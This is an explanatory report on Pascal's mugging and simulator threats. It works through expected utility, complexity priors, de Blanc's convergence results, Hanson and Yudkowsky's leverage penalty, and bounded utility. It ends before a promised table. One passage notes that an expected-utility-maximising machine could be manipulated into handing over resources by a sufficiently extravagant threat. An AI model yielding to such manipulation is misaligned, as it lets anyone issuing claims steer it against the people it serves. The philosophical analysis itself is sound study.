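# Paying off a simulator's threat when the chance of being simulated is tiny

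## The decision, and the ideas needed to analyse it

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when you do not know what will follow from your choice. The standard advice is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest total. This works well for deciding whether to buy insurance or carry an umbrella. It runs into difficulty when the possible harm is enormous but its probability is tiny, such as when someone who claims to run the world as a computer simulation makes a threat.

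Suppose you are alone in your kitchen one evening and hear a voice with no visible source. The speaker claims to be running your world on a computer and wants you to leave a ten-pound note on the doorstep before midnight. If you don't, he says, he will make you suffer more than anyone in history. You think this is almost certainly rubbish, perhaps a neighbour with a hidden loudspeaker or the start of an illness. But there is still some chance that it's true, ten pounds is not much, and the speaker can threaten as large a punishment as he likes. Should you pay?

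### What the speaker is claiming

In this report, a simulation is a computation that contains conscious people. A simulator is an agent who runs a simulation and can change what happens to the people in it.

Both definitions assume that a computation can contain a conscious person. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively accept this "substrate-independence thesis", on which the right computational structure can produce experience in silicon as well as in neurons. The philosopher John Searle, by contrast, held that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. If Searle is right, you can ignore the voice, because you are conscious and nobody inside the computer would be.

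Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, and that subjective time scales with the speed of the computation. If they are right, a simulator could hurt people in ways no ordinary blackmailer can, by copying the victim to multiply a punishment or by making it last for subjective centuries while an afternoon passes outside. The harm in these problems therefore has no obvious upper limit.

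The best-known reason to take simulation seriously is an argument the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Suppose that civilisations like ours tend to survive until they have vast computing power, and that some of them then run great numbers of simulations of their ancestors. Most people with experiences like yours would then be simulated, and since you cannot tell whether you are, you should expect to be one of them. So at least one of three propositions is true: humanity will very likely die out before it reaches that "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations hardly ever run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. The argument does not show which. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but generally declines to give a figure, partly because it would suggest more precision than he has.

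None of this helps the speaker much. "I am simulated" is a much weaker claim than "I am simulated by someone who will punish me for refusing", meaning that it rules out less and so is more likely to be true. The second claim also requires that this voice belongs to the simulator and that the simulator would really punish a refusal, and each added requirement can only lower the probability.

The addition about the voice probably lowers it a great deal. Bostrom is very sceptical of people who report glitches in the simulation. He thinks that even if we live in one, the most plausible explanations for such reports are things like hallucination, misremembering and fraud, because anyone able to simulate conscious people could presumably also stop them noticing anomalies. Simulators who want to learn how unsimulated civilisations develop would also have a motive for keeping quiet, because a simulation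 is less useful to them once its inhabitants have found out. Bostrom does allow that simulators could prove themselves, for instance by lifting you out into their own level of reality. A voice in a kitchen is much weaker evidence, since a loudspeaker could produce it. He says only that it is conceivable that simulators hand out rewards according to how their creatures behave.

### When the sum favours paying

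Your credence in a claim is your degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how good or bad it is. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability given the act.

The words "given the act" matter because an act can change the probability of an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He has forgotten that studying changes his chance of passing. It is easy to make the same mistake about the voice. Your decision should depend on how much paying changes your chance of punishment, which may be very little even if the chance of punishment is high.

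The economist Roger Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, treats the force of a threat between states as proportional to the probability that the threatener punishes you if you defy him, minus the probability that he punishes you even if you don't. We will call this difference the effect of paying. If you think a simulator would punish refusers 60% of the time and payers 59% of the time, the effect of paying is 1/100, the same as if the figures were 1% and zero. A simulator who torments everybody, whether or not they pay, gives you no reason to pay. The effect can even be negative, if paying marks you out as someone worth threatening again.

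Now let c be the cost of paying, p your credence that the speaker is a simulator with power over you, D the threatened harm and d the effect of paying. Let r be the probability that such a simulator punishes you if you refuse, and s the probability that he punishes you if you pay, so that d = r − s. Count a quiet evening with the money still in your pocket as zero. Then:

- expected utility of refusing = −(p × r × D)
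- expected utility of paying = −c − (p × s × D)

Subtracting the top line from the bottom one gives (p × d × D) − c, so paying has the higher expected utility exactly when p × d × D is greater than c. The two options tie when the harm equals c / (p × d), which is called the break-even harm. If d is zero or negative, there is no break-even harm, and no threat is big enough to make paying worthwhile.

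The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the world is a simulation with probability 1/1,000 and, if it is, the speaker is its simulator with probability one in a billion. Then p is 10⁻¹². If the effect of paying, d, is 1/100, then p × d is 10⁻¹⁴. If losing the ten pounds lowers your utility by 1 unit, the break-even harm is 10¹⁴ units, a hundred trillion times as bad as losing the money. If the speaker threatens 10¹⁵ units, refusing adds 10 units of expected harm while paying loses you 1 unit, so paying has the higher expected utility.

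It helps to see how the answer moves when the inputs do.

| Invented inputs | p × d | Break-even harm (c = 1) | Expected cost of refusing a threat of 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10 |
| Chance of a simulated world raised to 1/2 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10¹¹ | 5,000 |
| Chance that the speaker is the simulator cut to 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 0.00001 |
| Effect of paying cut to zero | 0 | none | 0 |

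Going from near-disbelief in simulation to even odds changes the break-even harm by a factor of 500. A small change in how much you trust strange voices could have a much larger effect, so Bostrom's argument bears on the least important of the numbers.

The extra suspicion in the third row offers little protection. A listener who becomes a million times more suspicious of voices raises the break-even harm to 10²⁰, but the speaker can then threaten 10²¹. The speaker can make D any size just by stating it, while you have to judge p and d from evidence. If your credences stay put while D grows, and you count a harm in full however large it gets, some threat will always exceed the break-even harm. Philosophers have attacked both conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value as one of four major challenges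 to expected utility theory.

### Would the simulator do it?

A threat is credible if the threatener would carry it out when refused. Many threats are not credible, for a reason the economist Thomas Schelling set out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Someone who threatens to ram a car that won't give way, or to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour, has no incentive to do it. He wants the concession, and once he has been refused, carrying out the threat only harms him further. So he needs some way to commit himself beforehand, such as staking his reputation or handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on going through with it. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) adds that a threat can also work if the victim is unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or if the threatener appears irrational.

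Some of these reasons to believe a threat are hard to apply to the voice in the kitchen. You can't inspect a contract signed outside your universe. Reputation, as Myerson stresses, exists in the opinion of others, and you don't know whether anyone else is watching. That leaves uncertainty and apparent madness, and the case has plenty of both. Anyone who runs your world could presumably delete the ten pounds from your wallet without asking, so the money can hardly be the point, and it is hard to guess what would be. On the other hand, the usual reason to doubt a blackmailer is that carrying out the threat would leave him worse off, and a simulator might lose almost nothing by punishing you. Some of these considerations lower d and others raise it. The 1/100 in the example is not an estimate of d, and probably nobody could give a good one.

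Schelling writes that a deterrent threat is "too large" only when its size makes people stop believing it, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. So the speaker who raises the threatened harm from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ may be believed less. But credibility may not fall as fast as the harm grows, and unless it does, the product p × d × D will keep growing.

### Three theories of what "if you pay" means

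The formula uses the probability of punishment "if you pay", and decision theorists disagree about how to read that "if". The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only B. A predictor, who has already left, put the million in B if and only if she predicted that you would take only B. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which she has been right 99% of the time.

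Under causal decision theory, you choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Nothing you do now can change what is in B, so you take both boxes and get $1,000 more than if you took only B, whatever B contains.

Under evidential decision theory, you choose the act that would be the best news about what happens. If you take only B, you can expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 if you take both, so you take only B and leave the $1,000.

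Under functional decision theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in other people's predictions of you. Yudkowsky and Soares compare you and the predictor's model of you to two calculators computing the same sum. The model's answer matches yours, so you take only B.

The dispute over who is right remains unsettled. Causal decision theorists grant that people who take one box end up richer, but they say the predictor is rewarding irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she rewards a predictable choice, which anyone can make, and ignores how a person arrived at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia article on causal decision theory also describes a compromise, in which it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose.

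If the simulator simply waits to see whether a note appears on the doorstep, as in the kitchen case so far, then paying affects the punishment only by causing or preventing it, and all three theories give the same value of d. The theories differ if the simulator worked out how you would respond before he spoke, perhaps by running a copy of you, and spoke only because you seemed likely to pay. A causal decision theorist takes the threat as a settled fact and asks what to do about it now. A functional decision theorist also asks whether a person who would refuse would have heard the voice at all. Schelling made the related practical point in 1956 that the time to show obstinacy is before the other party commits himself to the threat.

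The kitchen scene contains two problems that are easy to confuse: how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous harm, and whether to yield to threats at all. Changing the story separates them. Suppose the voice is replaced by an asteroid that has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of doing 10¹⁵ units of damage, and you could deflect it for ten pounds. Nobody is threatening you, but the expected harm is the same. If instead the speaker proves beyond doubt that he runs the world, the tiny probability disappears but the blackmail remains. A person could consistently pay to deflect the asteroid and refuse the blackmailer, or the other way round. Eliezer Yudkowsky's case of a mugger who threatens an astronomical number of simulated strangers mostly raises the problem of tiny probabilities. The case of a blackmailer who can predict her victim's answer raises the problem of yielding to threats, with hardly any tiny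 probabilities involved.

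## A stranger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of simulated people

The voice in the kitchen threatened one person, but the mugger in Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) threatens a vast number of strangers. He demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (In the 1999 film *The Matrix*, people live in a simulated world and take it for the real one.) Your only evidence for any of this is that he said it.

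The name alludes to the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that you should bet on God because the reward for being right is infinite. A common reply is that rival gods could offer equally infinite rewards, so the wager gives you no reason to prefer one god to another. Yudkowsky wanted a version with a finite number because that makes the reply harder to use.

### How large the number is

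The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised the arrows to write numbers too large for ordinary exponents. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3↑(3↑3), which is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987.

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑(3↑↑3). This is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) that contains 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A tower of only four threes equals a number with about 3.6 trillion digits.

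The mugger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, appears in a list that begins with 3. Each later entry is a power tower of threes, and the entry before it gives the number of threes in the tower. The second entry is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is 3↑↑↑3. The mugger's number is the entry at position 3↑↑↑3.

### Why a complexity prior does not help

Whether such an extravagant claim is improbable enough to ignore depends on how you set your initial probabilities. One well-known formal method is a complexity prior, which bases a hypothesis's initial probability on the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit (a 0 or 1) in that program halves the probability, so a hypothesis whose shortest program is 20 bits long starts at 1 in 1,048,576. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, starts from a prior of this kind and updates it on evidence.

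The mugger's story is more complex than it sounds in English. A program for it would have to specify the laws of an outer universe, a computer there of practically unlimited size, the mugger's mind and his connection to our world. If that took, say, a million bits, the initial probability would be 1 divided by a number with about 301,000 digits, far smaller than anything in the kitchen example.

The probability is still far too large to offset the number of victims. A program that computes 3↑↑↑↑3 is only a few lines long, so putting that number into the story adds perhaps another hundred bits. One more arrow might add ten. Those ten bits cut the probability by a factor of about a thousand, while the number of victims goes from 3↑↑↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky's example of a small probability is a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying that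 fraction by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

The gap arises because a complexity prior depends on a program's length, not on its running time or memory use. Yudkowsky considered penalising those as well, but called it a hack. This penalty would stop the mugger, but it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing than real galaxies.

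In the formula from the kitchen, c is now five dollars and D is the value of 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, so almost any positive credence p and effect of paying d will favour handing over the money. One reader objected under the post that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, which would make d zero. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. That is a weak reason to believe a mugger, but with stakes like these d only has to be very slightly above zero. (Whether opposite possibilities could cancel exactly is a question for a later case.)

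Yudkowsky worried more about machines than about people. Most people would laugh and walk on, even if they couldn't say what was wrong with the calculation. A machine that maximised expected utility with a complexity prior would act on the calculation, so a philosopher could take control of it as a joke. Yudkowsky had no solution, but he said he would doubt his own grasp of rationality before handing over the money.

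### Sums that never settle

The problem arises even if nobody threatens you. If you use a complexity prior, your calculation already gives some probability to infinitely many hypotheses in which an ordinary act, such as scratching your ear, decides whether 3↑↑↑3 people live or die.

Expected utility then becomes an infinite sum, which has a value only if it converges, meaning that the running total settles towards some number. Sums used to predict observations do converge, because every hypothesis gives an observation a probability between 0 and 1, so the terms shrink along with the hypotheses' weights. Utilities have no upper limit, so their terms can grow even as the weights shrink. Suppose the first hypothesis has probability 1/2 and utility 3, the second has probability 1/4 and utility 9, and so on, with the probability halving and the utility tripling each time. Each term is one and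 a half times the one before, so the total grows without limit. If some utilities are negative, the total may swing back and forth without settling.

Divergent expected utility is a worse problem than losing five dollars. A contributor to the online discussion *Tactics against antipascal mugging* wrote that you can at least solve the mugging by paying the mugger, but there is no similar solution when expected utility diverges. If neither paying nor refusing has an expected utility, you can't use the theory to choose between them.

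Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a variant of the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved a precise version of this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007). His agent puts a whole number into an unknown environment and gets a whole number back. It has tried finitely many inputs so far. De Blanc assumes that the agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the results, and that some computable function gives a positive lower bound on those probabilities, which need not be computable themselves. He also assumes that the agent's utility is an unbounded function of the output, and that its absolute value is never below that of some unbounded computable function. The expected utility of every untried input then fails to converge.

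The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. De Blanc takes an untried input, goes through a list of all programs, and tracks the largest output that any program so far gives for that input. He shows that this record overtakes every computable function infinitely often. He then turns each record-setting program into a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has observed, but on the untried input gives an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the record. Because the probabilities have a computable lower bound, they can't keep shrinking as fast as the record grows. So infinitely many hypotheses each contribute at least one unit, positive or negative, to the expected utility, and the sum can't converge. For computable utility functions, expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

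This doesn't quite cover the mugging, because de Blanc's agent cares only about what it observes, and the mugger's victims would die where you can't see them. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) treats agents that choose whole policies. In it, de Blanc notes that his result doesn't cover utility functions that depend on things the agent can't observe, although the argument might extend to some of them. He also considers ruling out some computable environments or using an uncomputable utility function, and gives an example of an uncomputable utility function that is unbounded but still has finite expected utility. He suggests that bounded utility may be the simplest solution.

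Even when every option has a definite value, there may be no best option. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an agent that ought to take a certain action eventually, but always does better by waiting one more step. The paper rules out such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which means roughly that changes in the very distant future have little effect on total utility.

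### The mugger who makes a promise

In the best-known philosophical version, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. He has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him magically the next day. Refusing would leave Pascal no worse off, but the expected-value calculation is the same as for a threat.

Pascal has told people that his utility is unbounded, that two happy days are worth exactly twice as much as one, and that he neither dislikes risk nor discounts the future. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, or one unit. When the mugger asks, Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers at one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), and the probability that he has them and will also keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. At those odds, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would exactly balance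 the loss of the wallet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which has an expected value of 100 units. Subtracting the wallet leaves Pascal 99 units ahead, or "nearly 100" as the mugger says, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Yudkowsky (2013) complained in *Pascal's Muggle* that these numbers are too small to show the problem. A thousand quadrillion is 10¹⁸, or roughly 2⁶⁰, so under a complexity prior, any story that takes more than about 60 bits to describe starts out too improbable to justify handing over a wallet. He would give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of being a simulator. The complexity penalty grows exponentially with the length of the story, so the mugger needs a number that grows faster, at least a double exponential such as a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros).

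He is right about the example, but the argument still holds, because Bostrom's mugger claims he can deliver any finite amount. However low a credence Pascal names, the mugger can offer enough to make up for it, as the voice in the kitchen could. In Yudkowsky's version, being suspicious doesn't protect you if your suspicion follows a complexity prior. The small numbers in the example obscure this by making it look as though Pascal was merely careless and a more suspicious man would have kept his wallet.

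Yudkowsky also complained that people had begun to use "Pascal's mugging" for any charity that claims very high stakes. High stakes create this problem only when the probability is also tiny.

### Should belief fall as the offer grows?

Pascal had given a better answer earlier in the dialogue. He first puts the chance that the mugger will come back with ten times the money at one in 1,000. When the mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, Pascal replies that he is much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100. The philosopher Peter Baumann points out in *Counting on numbers* (2009), a reply in the same issue of the journal *Analysis*, that the mugger never objects to this.

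Baumann compares the situation to a game in which you name a number n, your opponent names a number m, and your opponent wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. Few people would agree to go first. Pascal in effect went first when he committed to a probability of one in 10 quadrillion before he heard the offer.

*Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point in logical terms. For any fixed probability above zero, a large enough harm would justify paying. But your credence in a threat can depend on its size, and if that credence falls fast enough as the threat grows, no threat is worth paying five dollars to avert.

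These invented numbers show how fast p × d has to fall. Suppose the mugger threatens 10¹² units of harm and p × d is 10⁻¹⁴. The expected harm is 0.01 units, which is less than the 1 unit it costs to pay, so you refuse. The mugger then raises the threat to 10²⁴ units.

| How p × d responds to the larger threat | New p × d | New expected harm | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10,000,000,000 | yes |
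| Falls with the square root of the threat | 10⁻²⁰ | 10,000 | yes |
| Falls in proportion to the threat | 10⁻²⁶ | 0.01 | no |

Being more sceptical of bigger threats is therefore enough only if your credence falls at least in proportion to the size of the threat, however large it gets. You also need a reason why it should fall that fast.

A larger offer of money is less credible because a man who robs people for 10 livres probably doesn't have 20,000. This reason doesn't apply to magic. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 LessWrong post, objects to Baumann that the mugger would use the same mechanism to deliver any amount. Once you allow some chance that he can do anything, a larger payout requires no further power, so your credence stops falling while the offer can keep growing.

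Baumann's idea still has some merit. Even if you were certain of the mugger's powers, you would have to spread your credence over all the numbers of people he might really intend to kill, and those credences can't add up to more than 1. So nearly all enormous numbers must get a tiny share. But under a complexity prior, numbers with short descriptions are exceptions, and those are the numbers a mugger has time to say.

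### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that credence should fall at the required rate because your own position would be so unusual if the mugger were honest. Yudkowsky sets out this argument at length in *Pascal's Muggle*.

In a simple case, a universe contains N people, and the lives of nearly all of them depend on whether one person hands over five dollars. Before you find out which of the N people you are, your chance of being that person is 1/N.

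Yudkowsky allows for shared responsibility. Suppose that at most 10 occasions settle any one person's fate, and that at most 10 people make the decision on each occasion. Then at most 100 people help decide anyone's fate. If M people exist, there are at most 100 × M pairings of a person with someone who helps decide that person's fate. Anyone who helps decide the fate of N people accounts for N of those pairings, so at most 100 × M / N people, or a fraction 100/N of all people, can be in that position.

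The leverage penalty multiplies the prior probability of the mugger's story by this share. Let q be the probability that the story would have had without the penalty, and v the value of one life. The most that the threat can contribute to expected harm is then

q × (100/N) × N × v = 100 × q × v

and N has cancelled out. The mugger can add as many arrows as he likes without making the threat any more worth heeding.

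The leverage penalty needs the complexity prior too. If you gave the mugger's offer a probability of exactly 1/N, you would expect to save one life for five dollars, which is a bargain. Further hypotheses with N + 1 lives at stake, N + 2 lives and so on would each add one more expected life, so the sum would again grow without limit. Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties and lets the complexity prior supply q. Since the values of q for all the hypotheses add up to at most 1, the total can't exceed the value of 100 lives. De Blanc's theorem no longer applies, because probabilities that fall this fast have no positive computable lower bound.

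The leverage penalty lets you believe that your life matters if you have enough evidence. Yudkowsky supposes, very roughly, that the universe we can reach could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life, and that the hundred billion humans who have lived so far are responsible for whether it happens. Under the penalty, the prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes 226 bits of evidence, which you can get by looking around the room.

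### Evidence that can't convince you

The penalty causes another problem when the numbers are larger. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, and you decline because you are very unlikely to be that important. He then tears a hole in the sky, and through it you see an image of him at a keyboard. People in the next street are screaming, so they can evidently see it too.

You still can't believe that a googolplex of lives depends on you. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, you need evidence that is a googolplex times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he isn't. That is on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, and your eyes supply about a million bits a second. The chance that your neurons rearranged themselves at random and produced the scene will always be greater than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky calls a person in this position "Pascal's Muggle", after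 the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

The Muggle also has to reject well-supported physics. Yudkowsky imagines a colleague who presents simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. If the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, and we could prevent those people from existing by destroying ourselves. The Muggle can't accept that we have influence over so many people, and so must conclude that the equations are false, however well they fit.

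Yudkowsky's 2013 repair accepts the tiny credence and looks at what you would do with it. Call the number of lives on offer N again, and suppose your credence starts at 1/N. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest than when he is lying, your credence rises to about a billion divided by N. That is still practically zero. But N lives are at stake, and N times a billion divided by N is a billion, so you should pay the five dollars. You would do the same if he had claimed any other number of that sort. Stronger evidence makes the offer more valuable, and a bigger number doesn't. (This leaves out the complexity penalty, which would reduce the billion by a factor of q.)

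This seems about right as a guide to action, since you refuse the man in the alley and pay the man who can open the sky. Yudkowsky still found it suspiciously clever. He was uneasy about someone paying while claiming to be almost certain that the money will do no good. He said that if the sky really opened, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and listen carefully.

Yudkowsky has the mugger object that if you know some evidence would persuade you, you should raise your credence now. The mugger argues that a lifetime of evidence can't favour any hypothesis by a factor of more than 10 to the power 10²⁶, so anyone whom evidence could persuade must already have a credence of at least 1 divided by that number. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, that credence is enough to favour paying. Yudkowsky replies that his own position is logically incoherent, but that this is acceptable for someone with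 limited computing power. You may think a theorem has an even chance of being true until someone shows you a lemma that makes it obvious. Similarly, he says, real evidence, unlike imaginary evidence, can show that you set a prior badly. He called the problem "semi-open" and later changed that to "wide-open".

### Later objections

In December 2017 a critic on LessWrong argued that nobody really has credences like the Muggle's. Suppose that the stranger, with the sky still open, adds that if he is telling the truth, a particular long shot will win tomorrow's horse race. Most people would think that worth a small bet. Someone whose credence in his honesty was a billion divided by 3↑↑↑3 would ignore the tip, because they would think his story almost certainly false and a horse race has no astronomical stakes to make up for that.

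The critic also rejected the distinction between real and imaginary evidence. Suppose you can foresee that a hole in the sky would raise your credence to one in 1,000, and you think the chance of ever seeing one is 10⁻¹². Then your credence today should be at least 10⁻¹⁵. Limited computing power doesn't justify a lower credence, because you have already done the thinking. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because it needs no exotic assumptions. If N lives are worth N times as much as one, a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ again makes paying the mugger the choice with the higher expected value.

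The critic denied that value grows in proportion to the number of people. Given a choice between a certain future of 10¹⁰⁰ happy people and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² happy people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction, almost everyone would take the certain future. If value were proportional to numbers, the gamble would be ten times better. None of these probabilities is tiny, so distrust of tiny probabilities can't explain the preference. The critic concluded that utility is bounded, which matters more in the next case. A defender of proportional value can reply that people also respond to 10,000 deaths much as they do to 1,000, and on reflection regard that as a mistake.

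Another of the critic's objections is to Hanson's reasoning itself. Suppose there are N copies of you, and a simulator approaches one of them and kills all the others if that copy refuses to pay. If you are choosing a policy for every copy, it doesn't matter how unlikely any one of them was to be approached, so the leverage penalty doesn't apply. A commenter pointed out that the other copies will meet ordinary swindlers, and a policy of paying loses five dollars each time. The number of swindles also grows with N, so paying may not be the better policy.

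The critic accepted this, but argued in a follow-up, *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, that the comparison has no answer. Hanson's argument limits how many people can depend on one person's decision. It gives no reason to expect a finite number of people overall, and if everyone counts equally, the expected utility of a policy that all your copies share needn't converge. The follow-up compares this expected utility to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which has no sum, although grouping the terms can make it appear to equal 0.

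A second LessWrong writer replied to the original criticism within two days and defended refusing to pay on other grounds. This writer thought the mugger's story much more likely than five in a googolplex but still wouldn't pay, because paying people for mere claims encourages others to make them, just as robbers carry guns because victims hand over their wallets to people with guns. The writer would pay after the sky opens, since anyone who can stage that has easier ways to make five dollars.

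That is sensible advice about ordinary swindlers, but it faces the original problem. The policy protects money and honesty in the everyday world, and without a leverage penalty, even a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives outweighs them. The writer answered that people in the simulated worlds, and the simulators themselves, face similar choices, so the policy protects them too. This puts enormous numbers on both sides, and the writer gave no calculation showing which is larger.

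Another comment in *Tactics against antipascal mugging* points out that the leverage penalty works only when the mugger threatens a vast number of people. If he instead threatens to make one person suffer 3↑↑↑3 times as intensely, his threat no longer implies that you are the one person in 3↑↑↑3 who gets to decide, so the penalty gives you no reason to disbelieve him.

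## A simulator who threatens the listener alone with an immense punishment

The leverage penalty also has trouble with a threat that affects only the person who hears it. In 2013, a commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* raised the problem with this case. An ordinary-looking person claims on television to be an avatar of the "Dark Lords of the Matrix", who run the world as a simulation. He asks viewers to send him five dollars. He says that when he shuts the simulation down in a few months, he will reward everyone who paid with a huge number of years of happiness and punish everyone who didn't with a huge number of years of pain.

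The commenter said your credence in this should depend on how likely it is that the world is a simulation, that simulators would make such a weird request, and that this person's request is the real one. All three may be very unlikely, but none becomes proportionally less likely when the person names more years. The commenter left the number of years blank, in case some limit on computing power rules out anything like 3↑↑↑3.

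The speaker doesn't need a number that large. If one unit of harm is the loss of five dollars, and p × d is 10⁻¹⁴ as in the kitchen example, the break-even harm is 10¹⁴ units. If you would pay $5,000 to avoid a day of torment, that day counts as 1,000 units of harm, and about 270 million years of torment reaches the break-even point.

You can't dismiss this threat by caring less about strangers, because the victim is you. *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* asks why anyone should care about simulated people who can never interact with them, but that question doesn't apply here. The leverage penalty doesn't obviously apply either, since each viewer decides what happens to only one person.

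### Counting years instead of people

One commenter in the discussion tried to save the penalty by counting centuries of life instead of people. Yudkowsky had already allowed for something similar in his post, where he says the argument can refer only to "causal nodes" (points in a network of causes and effects) instead of people. A long punishment contains a vast number of moments of experience, and something has to produce each of them. So a moment that determines 10¹⁵ years of experience is as unusual among moments as a person who determines 10¹⁵ lives is among people.

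Suppose you live for 50 years before a punishment that lasts N years. If you treat the present as a random year from your whole life, the chance that it falls before the punishment is about 50/N. Let q be the threat's probability without this penalty. The expected length of the punishment is then about q × (50/N) × N, or 50 × q years, so N cancels out as it did with the mugger.

The next comment made the threat more concrete. A man claims to have an immortality drug and a self-repairing spaceship, and to have discovered that the universe will last another 3↑↑↑3 years. He says he will tie you up in the ship and launch it unless you pay him five dollars. If his other claims are true, the length of the punishment seems to follow from them, so it is hard to see why the length should make his threat less believable.

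One answer was that if he is right, you are very unlikely to find yourself at the beginning of such a long life. This resembles the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity probably won't last much longer. Someone in the discussion doubted that this reasoning applies to different stages of one person, because the Yudkowsky of 2013 remembers being the Yudkowsky of 2012 but not the reverse.

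The sceptic seems to have a point. If a man on television makes this threat in a million worlds and means it in one of them, one viewer in a million hears a genuine threat, whether the punishment lasts a week or 10¹⁵ years. The same reasoning would undermine the penalty for affecting many people, unless each world's probability must be divided among its inhabitants. Such a division is easier to accept for separate people, any of whom you might have been, than for the years of one life.

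Another answer was that a ship that lasts 3↑↑↑3 years must have a yearly chance of failure of roughly 1 in 3↑↑↑3, which no amount of testing could establish. The commenter therefore gave the man's claim about the ship a probability of about 1 in 3↑↑↑3. This is a good reason to doubt the claim about a spaceship, but a weaker one to doubt a threat from simulators, whose universe may have different physics. It also does little to rule out a duration of 270 million years.

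### Putting a limit on harm

Another commenter thought it was a mistake to adjust probabilities at all. Your probabilities are supposed to match the world, so you shouldn't change them because a calculation gave an answer you dislike. Utilities are supposed to represent what you prefer, so if maximizing expected utility would lead to an act you wouldn't choose on reflection, you can reasonably conclude that you got the utilities wrong.

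Bounded utility is the most common change of this kind. It means that there is a limit which no outcome can pass, however good or bad. Suppose that no punishment can count for more than a billion units, or a billion times the cost of paying. With a p × d of 10⁻¹⁴, the expected loss from refusing is then at most

10⁻¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 10⁻⁵ units,

or 1/100,000 of the cost of paying. You should refuse, and the speaker can't change that by naming a bigger number.

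In general, call the limit B. The expected loss from refusing can't exceed p × d × B, so every threat fails if B is smaller than the break-even harm, c / (p × d). A bound that is too high gives no protection. This matters because the most natural argument for a bound produces a very high one. A commenter estimated that a human brain has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and pointed out that it therefore has a limited number of possible states. If each neuron is either on or off, the number of states has about three billion digits. A long enough punishment must eventually repeat itself, and if repetitions don't matter, there is a limit to how bad it can be. But that limit could be a number with billions of digits, while the break-even harm has only 15. (Bostrom and Shulman would also reject the premise, since they count repeated experiences separately.)

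A more theoretical reason to accept some bound comes from the axioms that decision theorists often use to justify maximising expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage published these axioms in 1954, and they imply that utility is bounded but don't determine where the limit is.

Harm could count in full up to the limit and then stop counting, but it is more plausible that it levels off gradually. One simple formula for this is

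counted harm = B × x / (x + B)

where x is the harm before any adjustment. With B at a billion, small harms count almost in full and enormous ones approach a billion. The table gives the result for the kitchen's p × d and for a threat that is a hundred million times likelier to be worth heeding.

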